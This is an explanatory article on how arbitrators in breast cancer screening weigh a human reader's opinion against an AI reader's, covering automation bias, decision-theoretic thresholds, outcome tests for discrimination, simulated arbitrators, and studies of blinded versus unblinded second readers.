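# Arbitrator bias when the third reader knows which opinion came from an AI

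## How a disagreement between two readers reaches a third

In many breast cancer screening programmes, two specialists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), and a third specialist or a small group settles any disagreement. This step is called arbitration, and the person or group doing it is the arbitrator. Some programmes now use an AI system for one of the two readings. When the readings differ, the arbitrator has to choose between a colleague's opinion and the AI's, and usually knows which is which. Arbitrator bias here means giving the AI's opinion more or less weight than its accuracy warrants because it came from an AI. Researchers who review scientific literature face a similar choice when one of their two reviewers is an AI, but most of the evidence comes from breast screening.

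Having two readers costs more than having one, but double reading with arbitration finds 6–15% more cancers while keeping the number of women called back low, according to *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023). It is standard practice in more than 27 European countries, and in Japan and Australia. The difficulty is finding enough staff. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30%, and an AI that takes over the second reading removes almost half of the routine human readings.

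### One mammogram, two readings

A standard examination consists of four images, two of each breast. The first reader studies them, compares them with any images from the previous round, and decides whether the woman needs further examination. The opinion that she does is called a flag. The reader may add a written comment and sketch the suspicious area on a diagram. A second reader then studies the same images.

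The two readings are supposed to be independent. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes a Stockholm hospital where each radiologist works without knowing the other's opinion. But at the British and Hungarian sites that Sharma and colleagues studied, the second reader could look up the first reader's opinion.

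If neither reader flags the case, the woman gets the all-clear and waits for her next invitation. If only one flags it, the case is discordant and goes to arbitration. The arbitrator either returns the woman to routine screening or recalls her for more X-ray views, perhaps an ultrasound, and a biopsy if the suspicion persists. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

According to Warren and colleagues, the arbitration panel in the English NHS can see both readers' decisions in the screening database, along with the paperwork on which the readers wrote comments and drew diagrams. The panel can also compare the current images with earlier ones. But for about a quarter of the women at one of the two London centres in the study, the paperwork gave the reader's opinion without indicating where in the breast the problem lay.

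### Who arbitrates, and which cases

Australia's national standards let each service settle a disagreement through either a third reader, who must be a radiologist with a high level of expertise in screen reading, or a consensus reading by the original readers (BreastScreen Australia, *NAS Protocol Management Checklist*, 2022). New South Wales used a third radiologist before it introduced AI, according to Rough's *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage* (2026). In Victoria's standard procedure, a third radiologist also makes the final decision.

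English services decide locally how to arbitrate. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) covered services that used a single third reader and services that used a panel, and noted that some also discussed cases both readers had flagged. The government has since withdrawn that guidance, as its web page *Breast screening* (2016) records, but services still differ in which cases they arbitrate. In the study by Warren and colleagues, one London centre arbitrated only discordant cases, while the other arbitrated every case that at least one reader had flagged.

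The arbitration rule seems to change how people read. Among women without cancer, at least one of the two human readers flagged 6.4% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and 11.2% at the centre that arbitrated every flag. Warren and colleagues attributed the difference to the arbitration practices, and it disappeared after arbitration. The AI in the study performed much the same at both centres. Readers may flag more freely when colleagues will discuss the case anyway, whereas at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, two flags meant a recall with no further discussion. So the level of suspicion behind a human flag varies between programmes.

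Sweden arbitrates every flag by consensus discussion, in which two radiologists look at the images together and decide. Cossío, Schurz and colleagues (2023), in *VAI-B*, point out that Swedish readers record only positive or negative, both at the first reading and after the discussion, whereas some other countries grade the level of suspicion. At the Stockholm hospital, who joins the discussion depends on availability, so a radiologist may help judge a flag that he or she raised.

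### What changes when one reader is an AI

An AI can replace one of the two readers or join them. New South Wales has chosen replacement. BreastScreen NSW's *New machine reading technology* (2024) introduced Lunit Insight MMG, a commercial program, and said that at least one radiologist would still read every woman's images and up to three might. In January 2026 Rough reported that software would replace one of the two initial radiologists for all first-time screens. NSW Government's *BreastScreen NSW expands machine reading to all women following a successful roll out* credited the program with a predicted 20% fall in recalls, or about 500 women, by the end of 2025.

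A randomised trial registered for Victoria and South Australia also uses an AI as the second reader. According to *BRAIx RCT*, its entry in the Australian and New Zealand trials registry (ANZCTR), the first radiologist does not learn the AI's result, but the arbitrator sees both decisions and the regions marked on the images. This is source disclosure, meaning that the arbitrator knows which opinion came from the AI. Withholding that information is source concealment.

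ScreenTrustCAD, the trial that Dembrower and colleagues ran in Stockholm in 2021 and 2022, added an AI to the two radiologists, and a flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus discussion. In that discussion, the radiologists had the AI's score for the whole examination, an outline around each suspicious finding and a score for each outline. The Google system in the London study drew boxes on the images but displayed no scores.

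Either display is easy to tell from a colleague's paperwork. A radiologist might write that a patch of tissue has grown denser since the last visit, whereas a box marks a place without giving a reason, and nobody can ask for one. This difference matters most where arbitration is a conversation, because a radiologist who flagged a case may be in the room to defend the flag, but nobody will defend the AI's flag unless someone present agrees with it. Australia's second option, a consensus reading by the original readers, hardly works when one of the two readers is an AI, since only one person is left to discuss the case.

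The two opinions can also differ in whether they take earlier images into account. The Google system analyses only the four current images, so an arbitrator who can see that a lump has looked the same for years has relevant information that the AI did not use. But two of the three commercial systems that Cossío and colleagues installed on a Swedish testing platform accept examinations from different dates. The Google system's limitation also matters less for the first-time screens in New South Wales, because there will usually be no earlier screening mammogram to compare.

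An AI reader can also add to the arbitration workload. When the AI replaced the second reader in the London study, the share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. Adding an AI to two human readers has a similar effect. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a prospective study of 15,356 screening examinations, the number of cases for consensus discussion rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and the extra 861 cases yielded ten cancers that both radiologists had missed.

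### Measuring the decisions

Judging an arbitrator requires a way to count right and wrong decisions. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer. The figures are invented, but their proportions are not far from those of real programmes.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 75 | 300 | 375 |
| Not recalled | 25 | 9,600 | 9,625 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

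Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls, here 75 of 100, or 75%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall, here 9,600 of 9,900, or 97%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recalled women who have cancer, here 75 of 375, or 20%. English services monitor PPV under *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, aiming to find as many cancers as possible while recalling as few women as possible.

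Some of the 25 missed women notice a lump or another symptom before their next screen, and their cancers are called interval cancers. Others are diagnosed at the next screening round. Measured sensitivity depends heavily on whether researchers count this second group. Sharma and colleagues counted only screen-detected and interval cancers, and reported a sensitivity of 86% for human double reading at their UK sites. Warren and colleagues also counted cancers found at the next round, three years later, and reported 48%. The centres and the completeness of the records also differed, so the two figures should not be used to judge how well the readers performed.

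Arbitration trades sensitivity for specificity. In the London study, recalling every case that either of two human readers flagged would have given a specificity of 91.3% and a sensitivity of 55.7%. Arbitration raised specificity to 96.5% and lowered sensitivity to 48.0%. Some loss of sensitivity is hard to avoid. Public Health England noted in 2016 that the arbitrator cannot increase the sensitivity of the screen reading, because a cancer that neither reader flagged never reaches arbitration. Sensitivity falls whenever the arbitrator dismisses a cancer that a reader did flag.

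An AI also has an operating point, the score above which it flags a case. A lower operating point catches more cancers but sends more healthy women to arbitration. People choose it in advance. Dembrower and colleagues used 6,625 older examinations to find the score at which the AI and one radiologist together would detect 2% more cancers than two radiologists, then kept it fixed throughout the trial. For the London study, the developer tuned the system separately for each centre, using 10,000 cases from each. How often an AI's flag is right therefore depends partly on a setting that the arbitrator did not choose and may not know.

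### Bias or good judgement

Psychologists distinguish two ways people misjudge machines. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is at least as good as the human alternative.

At arbitration, automation bias would appear as deference, which means giving an opinion more weight than its accuracy warrants because of its source. An arbitrator who defers to an AI might recall a healthy woman because the AI marked a harmless area, or might send home a woman whose cancer a radiologist had flagged, because the AI marked nothing. Algorithm aversion would lead to discounting, which means giving an opinion too little weight because of its source. *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that the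 ScreenTrustCAD results raised both concerns.

A third possibility is that the arbitrator treats the two opinions differently because they differ in quality. The study of AI as a third reader shows how hard this is to rule out. Consensus discussion led to the recall of 149 (17%) of the 861 cases that only the AI had flagged, and 689 (49%) of the 1,403 that at least one radiologist had flagged. Cancer was also less common in the first group, at about one in 86 cases compared with one in 13, so the lower recall rate does not necessarily mean that the radiologists discounted the AI's opinion. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI, since the second group includes cases that two or all three readers had flagged. It was clearly reasonable to turn down most of the cases that only the AI had flagged, but determining whether the radiologists turned down too many would require evidence on how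 often each kind of opinion is right when the other reader disagrees.

Arbitrators' trust in the AI can also change as they learn how accurate it has been. The ScreenTrustCAD protocol, Capio S:t Göran Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence in a Population-based Breast Cancer Screening* (2022), ruled out any interim analysis of the AI's accuracy so that the results would not influence how much the radiologists trusted it.

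## How to tell bias from a justified difference in weight

To judge whether an arbitrator is biased, we need to know what an unbiased arbitrator would do with the same opinions. By the standard approach in decision theory, an unbiased arbitrator would estimate the probability of cancer from everything known about the case and recall the woman if that probability exceeded a threshold. The source of an opinion can legitimately affect the probability estimate, but it should not affect the threshold.

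### The ideal arbitrator

The probability is easiest to handle as odds. If one screened woman in 100 has cancer, the odds are 1 to 99. Evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often it occurs among women with cancer divided by how often it occurs among women without. If a reader flags 80% of women with cancer and 4% of women without it, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 20 (80% divided by 4%) and an all-clear has a ratio of about 0.2 (20% divided by 96%). When the two readers disagree, the arbitrator multiplies the starting odds by the ratio for one reader's flag and the ratio for the other's all-clear.

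Sharma and colleagues published the accuracy of the first human reader and of the AI at each of their sites, which is enough to do this sum for a real system. In Nottingham the AI caught about as many cancers as the first reader (76.9% against 77.8%) but flagged almost four times as many healthy women (10.4% against 2.7%). A human flag there has a likelihood ratio of about 29, and an AI flag about 7. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, a woman whom only the human reader flagged has a 7% chance of cancer, while a woman whom only the AI flagged has a 1.7% chance. An arbitrator who recalled the first woman and not the second could be responding to that difference in risk rather than showing bias. At the Hungarian clinics in the same study, the AI caught more cancers than the first reader and flagged fewer healthy women, so the order is reversed. The chance of cancer there is 2.5% when only the human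 flagged the case and 4.6% when only the AI did. Giving the two opinions equal weight would be a mistake in both countries.

These percentages are rough because they treat the readers' mistakes as unrelated. An obvious cancer is obvious to both readers, so the calculation overstates the evidence from a flag that only one of them raised. The percentages also rely mostly on cancers that human readers found at the time. Sharma and colleagues point out that in data like theirs, some of the AI's correct flags count as false alarms because nobody diagnosed the cancer, which makes the AI look worse than it is.

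The arbitrator also looks at the images, which complicates the weighting. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who already holds some evidence and then receives an AI's recommendation. It measures evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that independent pieces add up, and defines overlap as the share of the AI's clues that the person already had. If the person and the AI are equally capable, the right weight on each one's evidence is 1/(1 + overlap). The weight is therefore 1 when they share no clues, two-thirds when the person already had half of the AI's clues, and one-half when the person had all of them, so that the same evidence counts only once. Someone who ignores the overlap counts the shared clues twice.

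Two equally accurate opinions can deserve different weights. A colleague with the same training as the arbitrator probably notices many of the same things in a mammogram. If an AI detects different features, its opinion gives the arbitrator more new information and should count for more than the colleague's. Whether AI systems for mammography do differ from radiologists in this way is an empirical question. Kong and colleagues found that undertrust can partly offset the double-counting of shared information, so an arbitrator who discounts the AI may, by luck, land closer to the right answer than one who trusts it fully and ignores the overlap.

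The probability of cancer needed to justify recall depends on the benefit and harm of recall. Let B be the benefit of recalling a woman who has cancer, compared with sending her home, and C the harm of recalling a healthy woman. If the probability of cancer is p, recall is worthwhile when p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(B + C). *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula for the decision to treat a patient. The formula can also be used to work out the ratio of B to C from a person's threshold. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. An arbitrator with a 5% threshold considers a missed cancer 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary recall.

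B and C depend on the woman and the programme, not on whether a radiologist or the AI flagged her, so the threshold should be the same for both sources. An arbitrator who recalls a woman flagged by a radiologist but sends home a woman flagged by the AI, or the reverse, is biased if both women have the same probability of cancer.

Economists make a similar distinction in research on discrimination. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) distinguishes statistical discrimination, where a police officer uses a driver's race to estimate the chance of finding contraband, from taste-based discrimination, where the officer searches one race on weaker suspicion than another. US law forbids officers to do either in most circumstances. An arbitrator is under no such restriction, and the job includes considering how often the AI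 has been right.

An arbitrator can also apply the right threshold to the wrong probability. Someone who believes that an AI flag is half as informative as it really is will estimate half the true odds of cancer for every woman the AI flags. With a threshold of 5%, that person will send home every flagged woman whose true probability is below about 9.5%. To an observer, this looks the same as setting a higher threshold for the AI, and it does the same harm. Better information about the AI's accuracy might correct the mistaken belief, but it would do little to change an arbitrator who deliberately sets a higher threshold for the AI.

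Researchers can separate bias from a justified difference in weight by asking readers for a probability as well as a decision. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Each radiologist marked the probability of disease on a slider and then said whether the patient needed follow-up. The study compared those probabilities with what a perfect reasoner would have concluded from the same information. It found automation neglect, meaning that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own evidence. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy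 on average.

That experiment does not settle what happens at arbitration, because the radiologists weighed the AI's opinion against their own judgement rather than against a colleague's opinion. If people underrate all outside advice, including advice from humans, an arbitrator could underweight both opinions and still treat them evenly.

### The outcome test

Screening programmes record who flagged the case, whether the arbitrator recalled the woman and whether she turned out to have cancer, but they do not usually ask arbitrators for probabilities. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which looks for bias in this kind of record. He argued that if minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably been lending only to exceptionally reliable minority applicants. In arbitration, the test compares PPV by who flagged the case. If 20%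 of recalls after an AI flag lead to a cancer diagnosis, against 5% after a human flag, the arbitrator seems to be demanding stronger evidence from the AI.

The flaw is that PPV averages over everyone above the threshold, whereas bias concerns the people close to it. Simoiu and colleagues illustrate this with drivers. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone above 10%, whatever their race, will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers. The outcome test would wrongly suggest that they search black drivers on weaker suspicion. This problem, called infra-marginality, can also arise in medicine. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) warns that comparing the share of positive COVID-19 tests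 by race could mislead, because infection rates differed so much between groups.

In breast screening, the average cancer risk among flagged women can be far higher than the risk at the threshold for flagging. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026), 21 Dutch radiologists rated their suspicion for each examination on a scale from −100 to 100 during ordinary work. They flagged 921 of 40,829 readings, and 236 of those flags (26%) were cancers. The study used the ratings to predict the effect of flagging more or fewer cases. Five more flags per 1,000 examinations would find 0.14 more cancers, so about 3% of the extra flags would be right. Five fewer would miss 0.27 cancers, or about 5% of the flags given up. The radiologists were therefore flagging some women whose risk was only 3–5%, even though about a quarter of all their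 flags were right.

Another option is to look at recall rates and PPV together. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, prove that, under a certain assumption, a group with both a lower rate of favourable decisions and a higher success rate faces a stricter threshold. Suppose the arbitrator applies a single threshold to AI and human flags. If the AI's flags are riskier across the board, the arbitrator will recall more of them, and a larger share of those recalls will be cancers. If the AI's flags are less risky across the board, both figures will be lower. So a lower recall rate combined with a higher PPV can only come from a stricter threshold for the AI's flags.

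When the two comparisons suggest opposite biases, the method is inconclusive. This happened in the study of AI as a third reader. Arbitrators recalled a smaller share of the cases that only the AI had flagged, which could suggest that they discounted its opinion. But roughly 7% of those recalls were cancers, compared with about 16% of recalls among the other cases, which could suggest that they deferred to it.

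This reasoning depends on "across the board", which formally means that the ratio between the two groups' risk distributions rises or falls steadily as risk increases. Gaebler and Goel found that this was approximately true in data on lending, law students, criminal defendants and police stops. The condition fails when cases from one source are much easier to sort than cases from the other, and AI flags might well be easier to sort than radiologists' flags. A system with a low operating point could flag a few obvious cancers and many harmless findings, while radiologists' flags mostly fall in between. However, the human reader would usually have caught an obvious cancer too, so it would seldom reach arbitration as a disagreement.

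### Two arbitrators with the same record

An invented example shows how badly the comparison can go wrong. An arbitrator receives 1,000 human flags and 1,000 AI flags. Among the human flags, 140 cases have a 5% risk of cancer and 860 have a 0.5% risk. Among the AI flags, 50 have a 20% risk and 950 have a 1% risk. The arbitrator is fair and recalls every woman whose risk is at least 5%.

The next example changes the AI flags, so that 50 have a 20% risk, 90 have 6% and 860 have 0.5%. This time the arbitrator is biased and requires a 10% risk to recall on an AI flag, but still 5% on a human flag.

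| | Human flags | AI flags, fair arbitrator | AI flags, biased arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for recall | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 flags | 140 (14%) | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Cancers among those recalled | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| PPV | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Cancers among those sent home | 4.3 | 9.5 | 9.7 |

The fair and the biased arbitrator show the same pattern. Both recall far fewer of the women flagged by the AI than of those flagged by the human reader, and both have a much higher PPV for the AI's flags. The outcome test and Gaebler and Goel's combined test would indicate bias in both cases. The combined test would be wrong about the fair arbitrator because that arbitrator's cases violate an assumption it needs. Even a perfect count of the cancers among the women sent home would hardly help, since the rates of 9.5 and 9.7 per 1,000 are too close to tell apart without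 millions of flags.

Yet the biased arbitrator still does harm. The arbitrator would have recalled all 90 women with a 6% risk if a radiologist had flagged them. Not recalling them misses 5.4 cancers and spares 84.6 healthy women a recall. A 5% threshold means that a missed cancer is as bad as 19 unnecessary recalls, so the missed cancers are as bad as about 103 unnecessary recalls, while the bias avoids only 85. The net loss is modest because these women were close to the threshold. A bias that affected women at higher risk would do much more harm.

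The same record can also hide a bias in the opposite direction. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two situations in which police search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. The group searched more often faces the lower search threshold in the first situation but the higher one in the second, which is possible because innocent and guilty people are easier to tell apart in the group searched less often. Their threshold test estimates the thresholds and the risk distributions together. Since many combinations would fit the same rates, the test has to assume a shape for the distributions and a pattern in how they vary between places. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by 100 police departments, and few screening programmes could offer comparable data. Gaebler and Goel add that the results are sensitive to the exact form of the model.

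The AI columns are close to what has happened in practice. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a service in Aberdeen where staff reviewed 1,345 cases that the AI had flagged but routine reading had not recalled. They recalled 55 women (4.1%), of whom 11 (20%) had cancer. We cannot tell from those two figures whether the staff were fair to the AI.

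### What hiding the source would add

The most direct solution is a trial that hides the source of each opinion in a random half of the discordant cases. The two halves would contain the same mix of risks, apart from chance, so any difference in how often the arbitrator recalled cases flagged by the AI would come from knowing that the AI had flagged them.

In the example, the fair arbitrator would still recall 5% of the AI's flags if the source were hidden. The biased arbitrator could no longer apply the special threshold and would recall 14%. The 90 extra women recalled would include 5.4 with cancer, or 6%, which is above the 5% threshold, so recalling them would be justified. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared disclosure with concealment in this way, but for second readers rather than arbitrators.

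Knowing who flagged a woman often helps an arbitrator judge her risk, although the example assumes that the arbitrator can judge it without knowing. In Nottingham, an arbitrator who could not tell the AI's flags from the human reader's would not know whether a woman's risk was 7% or 1.7%, so even an ideal arbitrator would decide some cases differently. A change in the recall rate therefore shows that the source affected decisions, but not that the arbitrator was biased. To test for bias, researchers also have to count the cancers found in each half of the trial. If arbitrators who knew the source found fewer cancers for the same number of recalls, the knowledge did harm.

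The cancers are hard to count because nobody tests the women whom the arbitrator sends home. In Aberdeen the staff dismissed 1,290 of the AI's 1,345 flags, and the three-year follow-up for interval cancers was not yet available when de Vries and colleagues published. Randomisation makes the two halves comparable, but an arbitrator who wrongly dismisses cancers will still look accurate in either half until the cancers appear.

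Waiting to see whose cancer is later found helps only in part. Over 39 months of follow-up, Warren and colleagues identified 93 women with cancer whom the AI had flagged but the arbitrators had sent home. In 52 of them, the cancer was found only at the next screening round, three years later, and it may have been invisible or absent when the AI flagged them. Agarwal and colleagues avoided the wait by having five experienced specialists assess every case, whatever the radiologists in the experiment had decided. But these assessments are expert opinions, and specialists may miss the same early cancers that arbitrators do.

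Programmes that cannot hide the source could still draw on the Dutch approach by asking arbitrators to rate their suspicion before each decision. Researchers could then see how often cancer turned up just above and just below the threshold, separately for AI flags and human flags. In the biased half of the example, they would find a group of dismissed AI flags with a cancer rate of 6%, more than enough to justify recall.

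### Simulated arbitrators

Without such data, researchers have used old screening records to simulate what would happen if an AI took over one of the readings. The human reader's decisions are in the records, and the AI can analyse the old images. But the arbitrator never saw the AI's opinion, so the researchers have to make up the arbitrator's decisions.

Victoria's BRAIx project simulated an arbitrator in 2024, using 149,105 screening examinations from 2016 to 2019. In the original records, third readers had recalled 97.5% of the women with cancer who reached them and cleared 56.3% of the women without. When the AI replaced one radiologist and disagreed with the other, the program checked whether the woman had cancer and randomly decided whether to recall or clear her, making the correct decision at those rates. With this arbitrator, replacing one radiologist with the AI raised sensitivity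 from 79.8% to 82.3% and specificity from 96.0% to 96.3%.

They then made the arbitrator defer to the AI. In one version, the plainest form of automation bias, the arbitrator switched to the AI's answer in a set share of their disagreements, whoever was right. In another, the arbitrator switched only when the AI was right, and in a third, only when the AI was wrong.

Sensitivity stayed above the existing programme's 79.8% until the arbitrator gave way to the AI in roughly 30% of disagreements, whether the arbitrator switched indiscriminately or only when the AI was wrong. If the arbitrator always gave way, the programme would perform like the AI alone, with a sensitivity of 75.0% and a specificity of 96.0%. Sensitivity would therefore fall in a straight line from 82.3% to 75.0% as the arbitrator gave way more often, passing 79.8% about a third of the way along. Also switching when the AI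 was right made little difference to sensitivity, because the arbitrator already recalled 97.5% of cancers and the AI could add almost none. Switching only when the AI was right mainly improved specificity, because the arbitrator was recalling many healthy women whom the AI would have cleared.

Any indiscriminate deference to the AI leads to missed cancers, and at 30% it cancels the whole gain in sensitivity from introducing the AI, so 30% is not a safe level of bias. With a less accurate AI, the gain would disappear at a lower level. The BRAIx researchers simulated only bias towards the AI, but their figures allow a rough estimate for bias towards the human reader. An arbitrator who always sided with the human reader would reduce the programme to a single radiologist, with an average sensitivity of 66.3%. On a straight line from 82.3% to 66.3%, sensitivity passes 79.8% when the arbitrator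 wrongly rejects the AI's opinion in about 16% of cases. By that estimate, the programme could withstand only about half as much bias towards the human reader as towards the AI.

Other researchers reuse the decision that the real arbitrator made at the time. Sharma and colleagues did so in their simulation of 275,900 examinations, and they state their assumption that the arbitrator would have decided the same way after seeing the AI's opinion in place of the second reader's. This assumes that the source of an opinion has no effect on the arbitrator's decision.

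Replacing the second reader with the AI raised the share of cases needing arbitration from 3.3% to 12.3%, and many of the additional disagreements concerned women whose cases had never gone to an arbitrator, so there was no decision to reuse. For those, Sharma and colleagues used the original second reader's decision, which by definition agreed with the first reader's. If both radiologists had cleared a woman and the AI flagged her, the simulated arbitrator always cleared her. So although Sharma and colleagues assumed that the source of an opinion did not matter, their simulated arbitrator sided with the human reader in all of these cases.

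The effect on the results was large. The AI flagged 111 women with interval cancers, but the simulated programme recalled only 27 of them. Replacing the second reader lowered sensitivity by 2.2 percentage points at the UK sites but raised it in the Victorian simulation. The AI systems and populations also differed, so the arbitrator cannot account for all of the difference. But Sharma and colleagues expected a real arbitrator to find more cancers than their simulated one, partly because arbitrators see the earlier opinions and often take longer over a case.

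Results have also varied in other simulations, with sensitivity falling, staying similar or rising after an AI replaced one reader. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, which used Danish data, cites these earlier studies and attributes the variation to differences in the AI's threshold and the population. The choice of simulated arbitrator probably also contributes.

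The Victorian arbitrator may err in the opposite direction, towards optimism, because its 97.5% sensitivity comes from disagreements between two radiologists, where at least one trained person had seen something suspicious. A cancer that only an AI has flagged may be much harder for an arbitrator to recognise. When Warren and colleagues gave real readers disagreements between an AI and a first reader, one or the other had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, but only 8.8% were still marked for recall after arbitration.

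## How knowledge of a colleague's opinion sways human readers

Arbitrators may favour some human opinions over others even without an AI, and researchers need to know how much before they can judge what an AI changes. Most of the evidence concerns second readers. Some screening centres hide the first reader's opinion from the second reader, which is called blinding, and others show it, so researchers can compare the two groups. Arbitrators usually see both opinions, so there are few blinded arbitrators to compare them with.

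Practice varies because nobody has settled whether blinding is worthwhile. European guidelines used to recommend it, but the latest version does so only for research studies. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used records from five UK screening services in 2015 and 2016, and four of those services left the first opinion visible.

### Blinded and unblinded second readers in England

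*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) is the largest comparison of blinded and unblinded second readers. It used the records of 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres between 2012 and 2014, originally collected for a trial on reader fatigue. England's screening software has a blind-reading option that shows the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. Second readers were blinded for 34.2% of the women. They could still have looked for the opinion in the paper notes, but probably seldom had time. All cases on which the two readers disagreed went to arbitration.

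Second readers agreed with the first reader's flags more often when they could see them, disagreeing with 33.0% of visible flags and 38.6% of hidden ones. A statistical model that allowed for the woman's age and for differences between readers and centres gave a similar result. For a woman at her first screen whom the first reader had flagged, the chance of a second flag was 74.7% if the second reader could see the first reader's opinion and 69.8% if not. If the first reader had not flagged her, the chance that the second reader would was 2.3% either way.

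Cooper and colleagues call this influence alliterative bias, adapting a term from M. J. Smith's 1967 monograph on errors in radiology. Smith suggested that radiologists who read a colleague's report before forming an opinion tend to adopt its conclusion, and so repeat its mistakes. In the English data, only flags seem to have had this effect.

Most centres recall a woman without further discussion if both readers flag her, so a second reader who copies a doubtful flag prevents an arbitrator from seeing the case. If the unblinded second readers had disagreed with 38.6% of the first reader's flags, about 2,200 more women would have gone to arbitration, or 3 in every 1,000 screened. The published totals imply that arbitrators in England sent home at most about 80% of women flagged by only one reader. At that rate, copying would have caused up to 2.4 unnecessary referrals to the assessment clinic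 per 1,000 women. The actual difference in recalls between unblinded and blinded reading was 2 per 1,000.

| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 382,490 | 736,701 |
| Flagged by the first reader | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Flagged by the second reader | 4.73% | 5.18% |
| Recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |
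| PPV | 22.1% | 20.6% |

Blinding lowered the odds of recall by about 8% for a 60-year-old at her first screen (odds ratio 0.923) and by about 13% for a woman of the same age who had attended before (0.871). It made no clear difference to the number of cancers found (odds ratio 1.029, plausible range 0.970 to 1.089). Sensitivity, which included interval cancers over the next three years, was also almost identical, at 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without. The higher PPV therefore came mainly from recalling fewer healthy women.

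Something other than blinding may explain some of these differences. Of the 43 centres, 14 blinded the second reader, 23 did not and only six did both, so the comparison is largely between different centres. First readers also flagged fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though they had no earlier opinion to copy. They may have read differently because they knew a colleague would see their decision, or the centres that used blinding may have had more experienced staff or a different population.

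To reduce the influence of differences between centres, Cooper and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 179,573 women at the six mixed centres, and again found lower odds of recall with blinding (odds ratio 0.883). Those differences are therefore less likely to explain the whole result. But the readers controlled the blinding setting, and they may have been more likely to look at a colleague's opinion when a case was difficult.

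### A third reader in the Netherlands

*Discrepant screening mammography assessments at blinded and non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015), a Dutch study of 84,927 screening mammograms, avoided much of this confounding by having the same radiologists read both blinded and unblinded. According to *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus* (Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, 2017), 12 radiologists at three units switched between the two methods each month. The programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. A third radiologist who did not know the outcomes later reviewed the discordant cases, and the researchers worked out what would have happened if those decisions had counted.

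| | Blinded, no arbitration | Blinded, with arbitration | Unblinded, no arbitration | Unblinded, with arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 3.4% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Sensitivity | 83.2% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 72.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| PPV | 22.3% | 31.2% | 23.2% | 27.5% |

Adding a third reader to blinded double reading would have cut recalls by about a third but lowered sensitivity by 7.2 percentage points. Under unblinded reading, the third reader would have made less difference because there were fewer disagreements to arbitrate. Of the women recalled in the blinded months, 57.2% had been flagged by only one reader, compared with 29.1% in the unblinded months.

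Compared with blinded reading without arbitration, unblinding alone and arbitration alone each lowered sensitivity to 76.0%, but arbitration reduced the recall rate by 1.2 percentage points and unblinding by only 0.6. Having a third reader review independent opinions would therefore have spared twice as many women a recall as unblinding, for the same loss of sensitivity.

The Dutch second readers also seem to have been more willing than the English ones to accept an all-clear. In the unblinded months, the number of women flagged by both readers rose from 622 to 842, while the number flagged by only one fell from 830 to 346. If second readers had only copied the first reader's flags, women would have moved from one group to the other without changing the total. But the total fell by 264, even though the two halves of the study were about the same size. Second readers who saw an all-clear were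 probably less likely to raise a flag. This may be because a lone flag led straight to a recall in the Dutch programme, whereas an English second reader could leave doubtful cases to an arbitrator.

An independent second reader finds cancers that the first reader misses. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covered 99,013 screens, blinded second readers added 612 recalls to the first readers' 2,928, and 82 of the 612 women had cancer. A second reader who defers to the first reader's all-clear could miss some of these cancers.

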